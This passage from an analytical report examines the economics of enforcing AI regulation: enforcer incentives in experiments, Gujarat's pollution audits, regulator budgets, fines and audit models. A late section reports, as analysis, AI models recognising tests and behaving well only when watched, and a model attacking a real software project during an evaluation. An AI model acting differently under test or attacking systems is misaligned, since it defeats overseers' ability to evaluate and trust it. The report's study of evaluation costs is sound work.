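The experiment is only indirect evidence about the cost of enforcement. In the formula, halving the cost of an inspection has the same effect as doubling the reward. People may respond to the two differently, because an inspector always pays the cost but receives the reward only if there is a violation to find. A lower cost could therefore encourage inspections more than an equivalent increase in the reward.

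In *Fines as enforcers’ rewards or as a transfer to society at large?*, Baumann, Bienenstock and colleagues (2022) examined who should receive the fine. They recruited 447 people in Paris and put them in groups of three, each with an enforcer, a potential offender and a potential victim. Each participant began with 500 points. The enforcer could pay 50 points for a 50 per cent chance of detecting a theft. The offender saw whether the enforcer had paid, then chose how much to take from the victim, and kept half of it. An offender who was caught paid a 250-point fine.

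In one version, the fine went to a charity, so an enforcer who cared only about money would never pay the 50 points. In another, the enforcer kept the fine, so paying was profitable if the chance of a theft exceeded 40 per cent. Across the experiment, about three quarters of offenders took something. As the models of AI regulation assume, more enforcers paid when they could keep the fine. The increase was largest among people who expressed the least disapproval of things like tax evasion and drunk driving. Some enforcers also paid when the fine went to charity, which is hard to explain without a sense of duty.

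In a third version, enforcers could divert the charity's money to themselves without risk of punishment, and offenders learned of the enforcer's choice before deciding whether to steal. Of the enforcers who had paid to enforce, 65 per cent diverted the money. Self-interest therefore seems a reasonable assumption for most people in this setting, but not for the rest. Staff who choose a career in AI safety regulation may well be more conscientious than the average participant. If so, they would need smaller rewards to enforce the rules, but they would still need a budget.

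Offenders also seemed slightly more deterred when the enforcer kept the fine, even though the chance of detection and the size of the fine were the same. Baumann and colleagues suggest that offenders dislike ending up worse off than the person who caught them. The models of AI regulation do not include this motive, which is probably weaker in a company than in a student.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

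In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how enforcers' incentives affect pollution itself. They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which oversees about 20,000 industrial plants. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to commission a yearly audit from a private firm that they choose and pay. AI companies would buy regulation in much the same way under Hadfield and Clark's proposal.

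To guard against dishonest auditing, Gujarat recertified auditors every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and stopped firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. The system still worked badly. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements. When independent teams measured pollution at the same places, they found that 29 per cent of audits falsely reported readings within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it.

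The regulator gave the audits only a cursory review because it considered them too unreliable to use. Weak penalties were not the main problem, since the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and it punished violations surprisingly often when it had evidence.

The trial covered 473 plants. About half of them, chosen at random, spent two years under a new system with four changes:

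- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

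Auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from selecting more honest firms.

Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts. For the pollution comparison, Duflo and colleagues excluded plants that were also in a parallel trial of more frequent official inspections, to separate the two effects.

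### Were the backchecks a form of vigilance pay?

The second-year pay scheme resembles the vigilance pay that Bova and colleagues recommend. An auditor could earn the full fee at a clean plant but risked losing part of it by overlooking a violation. Inventing violations earned nothing, since a false reading would not match the backcheck. Unlike vigilance pay, the scheme ranked auditors against each other, so a quarter of them would have received the lowest fee even if all had been accurate.

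Accuracy pay alone would not have made honesty profitable for an auditor who had previously measured nothing. Duflo and colleagues estimate that such an auditor would spend about 26,000 rupees more per audit to do the work properly, but the best-paid auditors earned only 17,500 more than the worst-paid. After subtracting the extra cost, an honest auditor in the top group kept 26,500 rupees, while one who invented the readings and ended up in the bottom group kept 35,000.

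Auditors must have had another reason to report accurately. Duflo and colleagues suggest that they feared losing their certification, or their place in a well-paid programme, once the regulator could see who was misreporting. If so, a government could pay private AI regulators less for vigilance than the full cost of enforcement, provided their licences were valuable and it was willing to revoke them.

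The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system received all of them. Duflo and colleagues report non-experimental evidence, though, that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting in the second year. They also argue that the changes depended on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would have kept benefiting from a reputation for leniency despite the backchecks. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee had been too low to pay for measurements.

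Backchecks would be harder to use for AI. A second team can measure pollution at the same outlet with the same equipment, and half of the backchecks took place within ten days of the audit. A second laboratory could rerun some of a private regulator's tests on the same version of an AI model, but this would expose only invented results, not dangers that the tests were unable to detect. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of fairly similar plants. With only a few frontier developers and qualified evaluators, random assignment would do less to prevent close relationships between them.

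The researchers also raised the money for the central fund and assigned the auditors themselves. The trial therefore shows that auditors respond when somebody checks their work, but not that a government agency would keep paying for the checks after reporting improved.

### Language models as players

Buscemi and colleagues tested the three-player AI game with two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Three copies of the same model played the user, the developer and the regulator, without communicating. The prompt described the game and its payoffs. The researchers set the enforcement cost at 0.5 or 5 and the risk factor at −0.1 or 0.2, and tried several rewards for catching unsafe developers. They ran games of one round and of ten.

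These are the main patterns in the one-round games, alongside the predictions of the evolutionary model:

| Conditional trust | Enforcement cost | Predicted | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0.5 | enforcement in some periods if the reward is high enough | mostly no adoption, but some adoption with safety and enforcement at ε = 0.2 | similar to GPT-4o |
| no | 5 | mostly passive regulators and unsafe development | mostly no adoption, with a mix of safe and unsafe development | adoption, safe development and enforcement |
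| yes | 0.5 | adoption, safe development and enforcement | mostly as predicted | no adoption, unsafe development, passive regulators |
| yes | 5 | little adoption, with passive or intermittent enforcement | more adoption and compliance than predicted | no adoption, unsafe development, passive regulators |

When GPT-4o played the users, developers and regulators without conditional trust, all three cooperated noticeably only if the cost of enforcement was low (0.5) and unsafe AI was still useful. GPT-4o regulators also enforced more often when the reward was higher, which fits the theory.

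Conditional trust made GPT-4o's players more trusting and compliant at both enforcement costs, but it made Mistral Large's players stop cooperating altogether. Mistral Large's response is close to the prediction when enforcement is expensive. It makes little sense when enforcement costs 0.5, because a regulator that enforces for a conditional user then earns at least 3, while a passive one earns nothing.

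GPT-4o played closer to the theory when the game was repeated. Over ten rounds with low enforcement costs, users tended to adopt AI, developers to build it safely and regulators to enforce, if unsafe AI was still useful and the reward for catching unsafe developers was low. With high enforcement costs, users tended not to adopt, developers tended to build unsafely, and only some regulators enforced. Developers and regulators usually started out cooperative and became less so, while users showed little trust throughout.

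Mistral Large's players became less cooperative in the early rounds and then recovered. The paper is inconsistent about the case where trust was also conditional. Its results section reports that Mistral Large's players mostly trusted and complied in the repeated games, but its discussion concludes that users would not trust in this case.

Another test by Buscemi and colleagues raises more serious doubts. They gave one player at a time a short description of its character, such as a "strict" or "lenient" regulator. The games used conditional trust, an enforcement cost of 0.5 and a risk factor of −0.1. Under these settings, the evolutionary model predicts adoption, safety and enforcement almost all the time. With most descriptions, the games played by both language models ended in no adoption, unsafe development and passive regulators. GPT-4o had cooperated in the same setting without a description,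 so a few words about character could outweigh the payoffs.

The payoffs may have had little influence in other settings too. Without conditional trust, Mistral Large's regulators enforced at a cost of 5 even when developers were safe, so there was no violation to catch and they lost 5 whatever the reward. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models partly repeated attitudes to AI regulation from their training data. The prompts may have encouraged this by calling the players "user", "developer" and "regulator". Baumann and colleagues called their human participants Player A, B and C. Using similarly neutral labels for the models would help to separate the effect of the payoffs from the models' associations with the roles.

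GPT-4o and Mistral Large are also much weaker than current models, which might work out the payoffs more reliably. Balabanova and colleagues had language models play their game, which includes the media, but they used the same two models and only one round, so their experiment is not an independent check with newer models.

### Training an auditor with rewards

A language model gains nothing from a payoff that appears only in its prompt, but rewards during training change how it behaves. Agarwal and colleagues used such rewards to study enforcement incentives with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One copy, the solver, wrote a program or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, could write a test intended to expose a mistake in the program.

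The researchers compared fixed rewards with rewards that changed during training. In the adaptive version, a controller chose among eight sets of rewards for the solver and auditor, and favoured those that had recently produced the best results. At the start, the solver gave a wrong answer to about 62 per cent of problems. After training, the figures were:

| Training method | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
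| solver alone | 62.2% |
| solver and auditor, fixed reward for correctness | 60.8% |
| solver and auditor, fixed detailed rewards | 59.8% |
| solver and auditor, adaptive rewards | 28.6% |

Adding an auditor with fixed rewards had almost no effect, but adjusting the rewards cut wrong answers by more than half. This fits the theory, which predicts that an auditor loses its reason to check once the solver improves. A government might likewise have to adjust what it pays regulators as developers' behaviour changes.

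Some of the improvement came from answering less often. On a separate set of 400 programming problems, the solver trained with adaptive rewards gave wrong answers to 57 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the one trained with a fixed reward for correctness. It also solved fewer problems, because it declined to answer many more. An AI regulator would be doing the equivalent if it prevented unsafe systems partly by discouraging companies from releasing anything.

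Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may account for some of the difference. The controller changed the solver's rewards as well as the auditor's. A cleaner test of the regulator's incentives would keep the solver's rewards fixed and vary only the auditor's cost of checking and its reward for finding a mistake.

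## What it costs to enforce AI rules, and what lowers the cost

The models express enforcement costs, penalties and rewards in arbitrary units. Public figures from late 2026 give rough real-world values for some of them, but the most important, the cost of properly policing a single developer, is still a guess.

### Budgets and staff

The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the government but cannot fine anyone. In October 2025, its parent department, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for it in 2025–26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029–30. DSIT later reported that the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models.

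These numbers give a rough upper limit on the average cost of evaluating a model. If the institute had spent £66 million a year for two and a half years and done nothing but test 30 models, each evaluation would have cost £5.5 million. The true average is probably well below that, because the institute also does research and builds testing software that others use.

The EU's AI Office has enforcement powers. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, according to a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). If we assume that each of those 72 people costs €150,000 a year, the two teams cost about €11 million a year, or about €1.1 million per developer if spread over ten frontier developers.

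Hiring may limit a regulator more than money does. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million the UK institute started with, but it also reported that the institute could operate much more freely. At least two people had left the AI Office for the institute that year. A regulator that cannot hire evaluators faces a very high enforcement cost whatever its budget.

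The office's workload is also growing. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff for the office, subject to the 2027 EU budget. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The comparison leaves out the United States because the current budget of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation is uncertain.

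### The penalty

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Christoph puts the maximum fine at more than €9 billion, which would pay for the AI Office's two teams for about 800 years.

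The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model with access to its source code, and order the provider to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, much as the US government forced two models off the market in June 2026. Such an order could cost a company with many European customers more than the fine.

Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion can save €50 million by skipping safety work on a new model. The maximum fine is €300 million, so a regulator committed to inspecting just over one release in six would deter it, provided that inspections always uncover the violation. At €5 million per evaluation, the inspections would cost an average of about €0.83 million per release. But if the company expects a fine of only a tenth of the maximum, or €30 million, even inspecting every release would not deter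 it.

Companies may have reason to expect small fines. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 1.3 per cent of investigations by EU data-protection authorities from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine, and that many of those fines were later reduced. The legal maximum is therefore a poor guide to u, the penalty in the models. The low rate does not prove that enforcement is weak, since some investigations presumably found nothing wrong.

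The AI Office has at least started to use its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). These requests are its cheapest tool, and the answers should help it decide which models to evaluate.

### What regulators gain and lose by enforcing

The AI Office depends on the EU budget and the UK institute on a government department, so neither earns more when people adopt AI. The models' term for adoption revenue, b_R, is therefore close to zero for both, and conditional trust alone gives neither a financial reason to enforce.

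The UK institute's budget seems to follow public alarm more than AI adoption. DSIT planned no increase before 2030, but in October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes the increase as coming amid growing concern after security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. If funding follows incidents, an agency that prevents them gives the government less reason to fund it.

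Developers have also begun to offer public bodies resources in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million of model credits to a UK biosecurity initiative, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). Similar credits would make testing cheaper for a regulator but leave the regulator dependent on companies it has to inspect.

The reward for catching a violation, b_fo, is harder to find. Fines imposed by the Commission go into the EU's general budget, so the AI Office gets no money from them. Its staff may gain professional pride or a better reputation, but there is no reliable way to quantify either.

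The cost of punishing, v, could be much larger than salaries and legal fees. Soares recounts that after the Commission announced it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Better tests do not reduce this kind of cost. If officials expect a trade dispute whenever they fine an American developer, v may exceed any reward, and in the models a regulator then never enforces the rules.

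### What happens when inspections get cheaper

An agency's cost per violation found is the cost of an inspection divided by the chance that it uncovers a violation:

c_R / (wλ),

where w is again the violation rate and λ the chance of detection. If an inspection costs €1 million, a tenth of developers are unsafe and inspections find half of them, each violation found costs €20 million. Cheaper inspections, more sensitive tests and better targeting all lower this figure at first.

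Developers then respond by violating less often. At the equilibrium of the game between one regulator and one developer,

c_R / (wλ) = b_fo − v.

The cost per violation found therefore returns to the net reward for a catch, however cheap inspections become. An official who judged a new inspection tool by that measure would conclude that it had done nothing, even though violations had fallen.

### More tests

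A regulator can often choose how closely to check for violations. Lin and colleagues model this choice for machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular people's data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Thorough removal makes the model less accurate, so its operator is tempted to do less than the law requires. An auditor can only test statistically for traces of the data.

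Let s measure how much influence remains, with zero meaning none. In the main version of the game, a single test misses the remaining influence with probability e^(−s), so m independent tests detect it with probability

1 − e^(−ms).

If a test costs c and a detected violation brings in a fine f, the auditor's best number of tests is

m = (1/s) × ln(fs/c),

as long as s is above c/f. Below that level the expected fines do not cover the cost of even a little testing, and the auditor does none. With a fine of 20, the auditor chooses:

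| Remaining influence (s) | Tests at a cost of 1 | Detected | Tests at a cost of 0.5 | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% | 13.9 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% | 13.9 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% | 6.0 | 95% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% | 3.7 | 98% |

Cheaper testing helps most with detecting small violations, because they take many tests to find. At s = 0.1, halving the cost of each test leaves the auditor's total spending at 6.9 but raises the chance of detection from 50 to 75 per cent.

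The operator anticipates this. With Lin and colleagues' simulation values and requests to delete 5 per cent of the training data, the two sides settle at s = 0.14 and a detection rate of 64 per cent. Halving the cost of a test lowers s to 0.12, raises detection to 79 per cent and reduces the auditor's spending from 7.4 to 6.6. Doubling the fine to 40 instead lowers s to 0.10 but nearly doubles spending, from 7.4 to 14, because the auditor values the revenue from fines and tests more to collect it.

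Raising the fine has less effect as the fine grows. Raising it from 2 to 20 lowers s from 0.60 to 0.14, but raising it from 20 to 40 lowers s only to 0.10. The operator loses more accuracy with each further improvement in deletion.

Lin and colleagues also compare secret audits with audits whose intensity the auditor announces in advance. Announcing always leaves the auditor better off because it lets the auditor commit to an intensity. But an auditor that cares enough about fine revenue commits to fewer tests and accepts worse compliance. This is a milder version of the perverse result for a regulator that profits from violations.

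The experiments behind these values used a model with only 7,850 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. The model's size makes the results hard to apply to frontier AI, but the assumption that tests are independent is a bigger obstacle. If a testing method cannot detect 30 per cent of violations, repeating it cannot raise detection above 70 per cent, and a regulator would do better to pay for a different method.

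### Entry fees that keep unsafe developers away

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get developers to stay out of the market voluntarily when they know that their models break the rules. A developer pays a fee to enter and receives a licence whose value depends on how its model performs in tests. The regulator sets the terms so that a non-compliant developer cannot expect to recover the fee.

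The simplest licence is worth a fixed amount if the model passes a test and nothing if it fails. One of the paper's experiments uses a fee of 15 and a maximum licence value of 250, so the fee deters non-compliant developers if their models pass no more than 15/250, or 6 per cent, of the time. If their models pass 4 per cent of the time, a non-compliant developer who enters expects to earn 10 from the licence, which is 5 less than the fee. If compliant models pass 80 per cent of the time, a compliant developer expects to earn 200, which is 185 more than the fee.

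This saves work because the regulator tests only the models that developers submit. The test can make mistakes because the scheme also relies on what developers privately know about their models. In an experiment with image classifiers, Singh and colleagues compared a model that identified birds mostly from the photo's background with one trained to rely less on the background. The second model's licence grew to the maximum of 250, while the first never recovered its fee.

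The method works only for some rules. Suppose a rule requires a model to be at least 80 per cent accurate for each of two groups of people. One model is 95 per cent accurate for the first group and 65 per cent for the second, and another is the reverse. Both break the rule, but a company can pass without improving either model by picking between them at random for each user, which averages 80 per cent accuracy for both groups.

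Singh and colleagues prove that entry terms can separate compliant from non-compliant developers perfectly only if every random mixture of non-compliant models also counts as non-compliant and the set of non-compliant results includes its boundary. Requiring a minimum weighted average of the two groups' scores meets the mixture condition, but setting a separate minimum for each group usually does not. This is a serious restriction because regulators like checklists of separate requirements. A regulator can ban the mixtures too, but this shuts out honest developers whose single model produces the same scores.

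The fee could also be very large, because it must be at least the value of the licence multiplied by the chance that a non-compliant model passes the test. For a licence worth €10 billion and a test that wrongly passes 6 per cent of such models, the fee would be at least €600 million. A test that wrongly passes 1 per cent would cut that minimum to €100 million. Even then, a small company with a safe model might be unable to raise the money.

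The mechanism may work least well on the developers who most need deterring, because it relies on developers judging their own models correctly and acting rationally. A developer that wrongly believes its dangerous model is safe would pay the fee and enter.

### Tips and targeting

A regulator can find more violations per inspection by choosing better whom to inspect. Suppose an inspection costs €1 million and detects a violation half the time when there is one. If a tip leads the regulator to a developer with a 50 per cent chance of being in violation, rather than 10 per cent, the average cost per violation found falls from €20 million to €4 million.

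The AI Office has set up channels for tips, including a complaint form, a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Employees are probably the most valuable source, because they may see the decision to cut corners as well as its results.

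The Commission also plans to send more information requests to companies that have not signed its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta, for example, had not signed by July 2026. This policy gives companies a reason to sign and saves the Commission effort on those that do. But if the Commission almost never inspected signatories, a company that had no intention of keeping its promises could sign to avoid scrutiny.

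### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators spend much of their effort working out what a developer's own staff already know. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, had access similar to its own employees'. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covered METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

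Being able to read internal test results and talk to engineers should considerably lower the cost of finding violations. Someone with this access does not have to reconstruct a problem by sending thousands of questions to a finished model, and may learn about incidents that no outside test would reveal.

Who benefits from METR's assessments depends on what it can publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Even narrow redactions can matter a lot. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason may well be sound, but users and governments then have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

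The companies also chose their own assessors, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the trial there, and the assessors cannot fine anyone. The EU avoids both weaknesses through its power to demand access and appoint independent experts. The AI Office could combine the two approaches by requiring companies to show it the unredacted reports.

### Automated tests and models that recognise them

Automated tests are now very cheap to run. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. The median run cost $168. At that price, a hundred runs would cost less than $17,000, which is less than one per cent of the £5.5 million ceiling for a whole evaluation.

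Enforcement costs therefore depend mainly on the people who design tests and interpret the results. More capable models make that work harder, partly because tests stop being informative once models can beat them. A model first beat the institute's small, weakly defended network in April 2026, and by December a model had also beaten the institute's hardest network. Suppose a test costs £2 million to build. It costs £100,000 per model if it stays informative for 20 models, but £500,000 per model if it lasts for only four.

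Enforcement also costs more when models can recognise tests. If an unsafe model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 per cent of them, testing reveals only a fifth of the violations it otherwise would, so each violation found costs five times as much. Repeating a test may not help, because a model that recognised it once will probably recognise it again.

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the AI Security Institute. When the institute later investigated, newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, or just better at spotting tests. A regulator would have to pay for more realistic tests to find out which.

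Tests are getting cheaper to run, which lowers c_R, but more expensive to design, which raises it. Automation will probably make enforcement cheap for well-understood problems such as toxic language, but the cost of policing deliberate misbehaviour by the most capable models could easily rise.

### What the assumption of perfect enforcement hides

Many models of AI regulation avoid these difficulties by assuming that companies obey every rule. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, explicitly assumes full compliance, along with a well-designed audit, large enough fines and a fixed administrative cost for the regulator. In this model, a provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, and both the provider and the firms can pay for safety training.

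Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard never reduces total safety investment. A standard below the level firms would choose anyway changes nothing, and a higher one raises investment, though a very strict one could make firms give up the technology. This is more encouraging than Laufer and colleagues' result, in which a weak standard lowers safety.

The result here depends heavily on the assumption of a fixed administrative cost. In a simple case of Tsoy's model that leaves out the provider's contribution, a firm that buys k units of safety training pays k for them and loses 100/k through accidents. Without regulation it chooses k = 10, where its total cost is 20. A standard above 10 raises that cost, so the firm saves money by ignoring it. The table shows the lowest inspection rate at which complying costs the firm no more than ignoring the standard, given a fine of 10 and an inspection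 cost of 1.

| Required safety training | Saving from ignoring the rule | Inspection rate needed | Inspection cost per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 15 | 1.7 | 17% | 0.17 |
| 20 | 5 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 30 | 13.3 | impossible | – |

Raising the standard from 15 to 20 triples the cost of enforcing it. At 30, firms would rather pay the fine than comply, even if they were certain to be inspected.

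Now suppose the government raises the standard from 15 to 20 but leaves the regulator's budget unchanged, so the regulator still inspects just over 17 per cent of firms. A firm that ignores the new rule saves 5 and expects to pay about 1.7 in fines, so the stricter standard leads every firm to cut its safety training from 15 back to 10. This cannot happen in a model that assumes perfect enforcement, but it could happen if a legislature adds duties faster than it adds inspectors.

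The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which will now apply from December 2027 rather than August 2026, and from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Christoph notes that the original proposal tied the delay to the readiness of technical standards and of the bodies that assess compliance. The delay leaves these systems without the new rules for longer, but it is probably better than applying rules that companies learn they can ignore.
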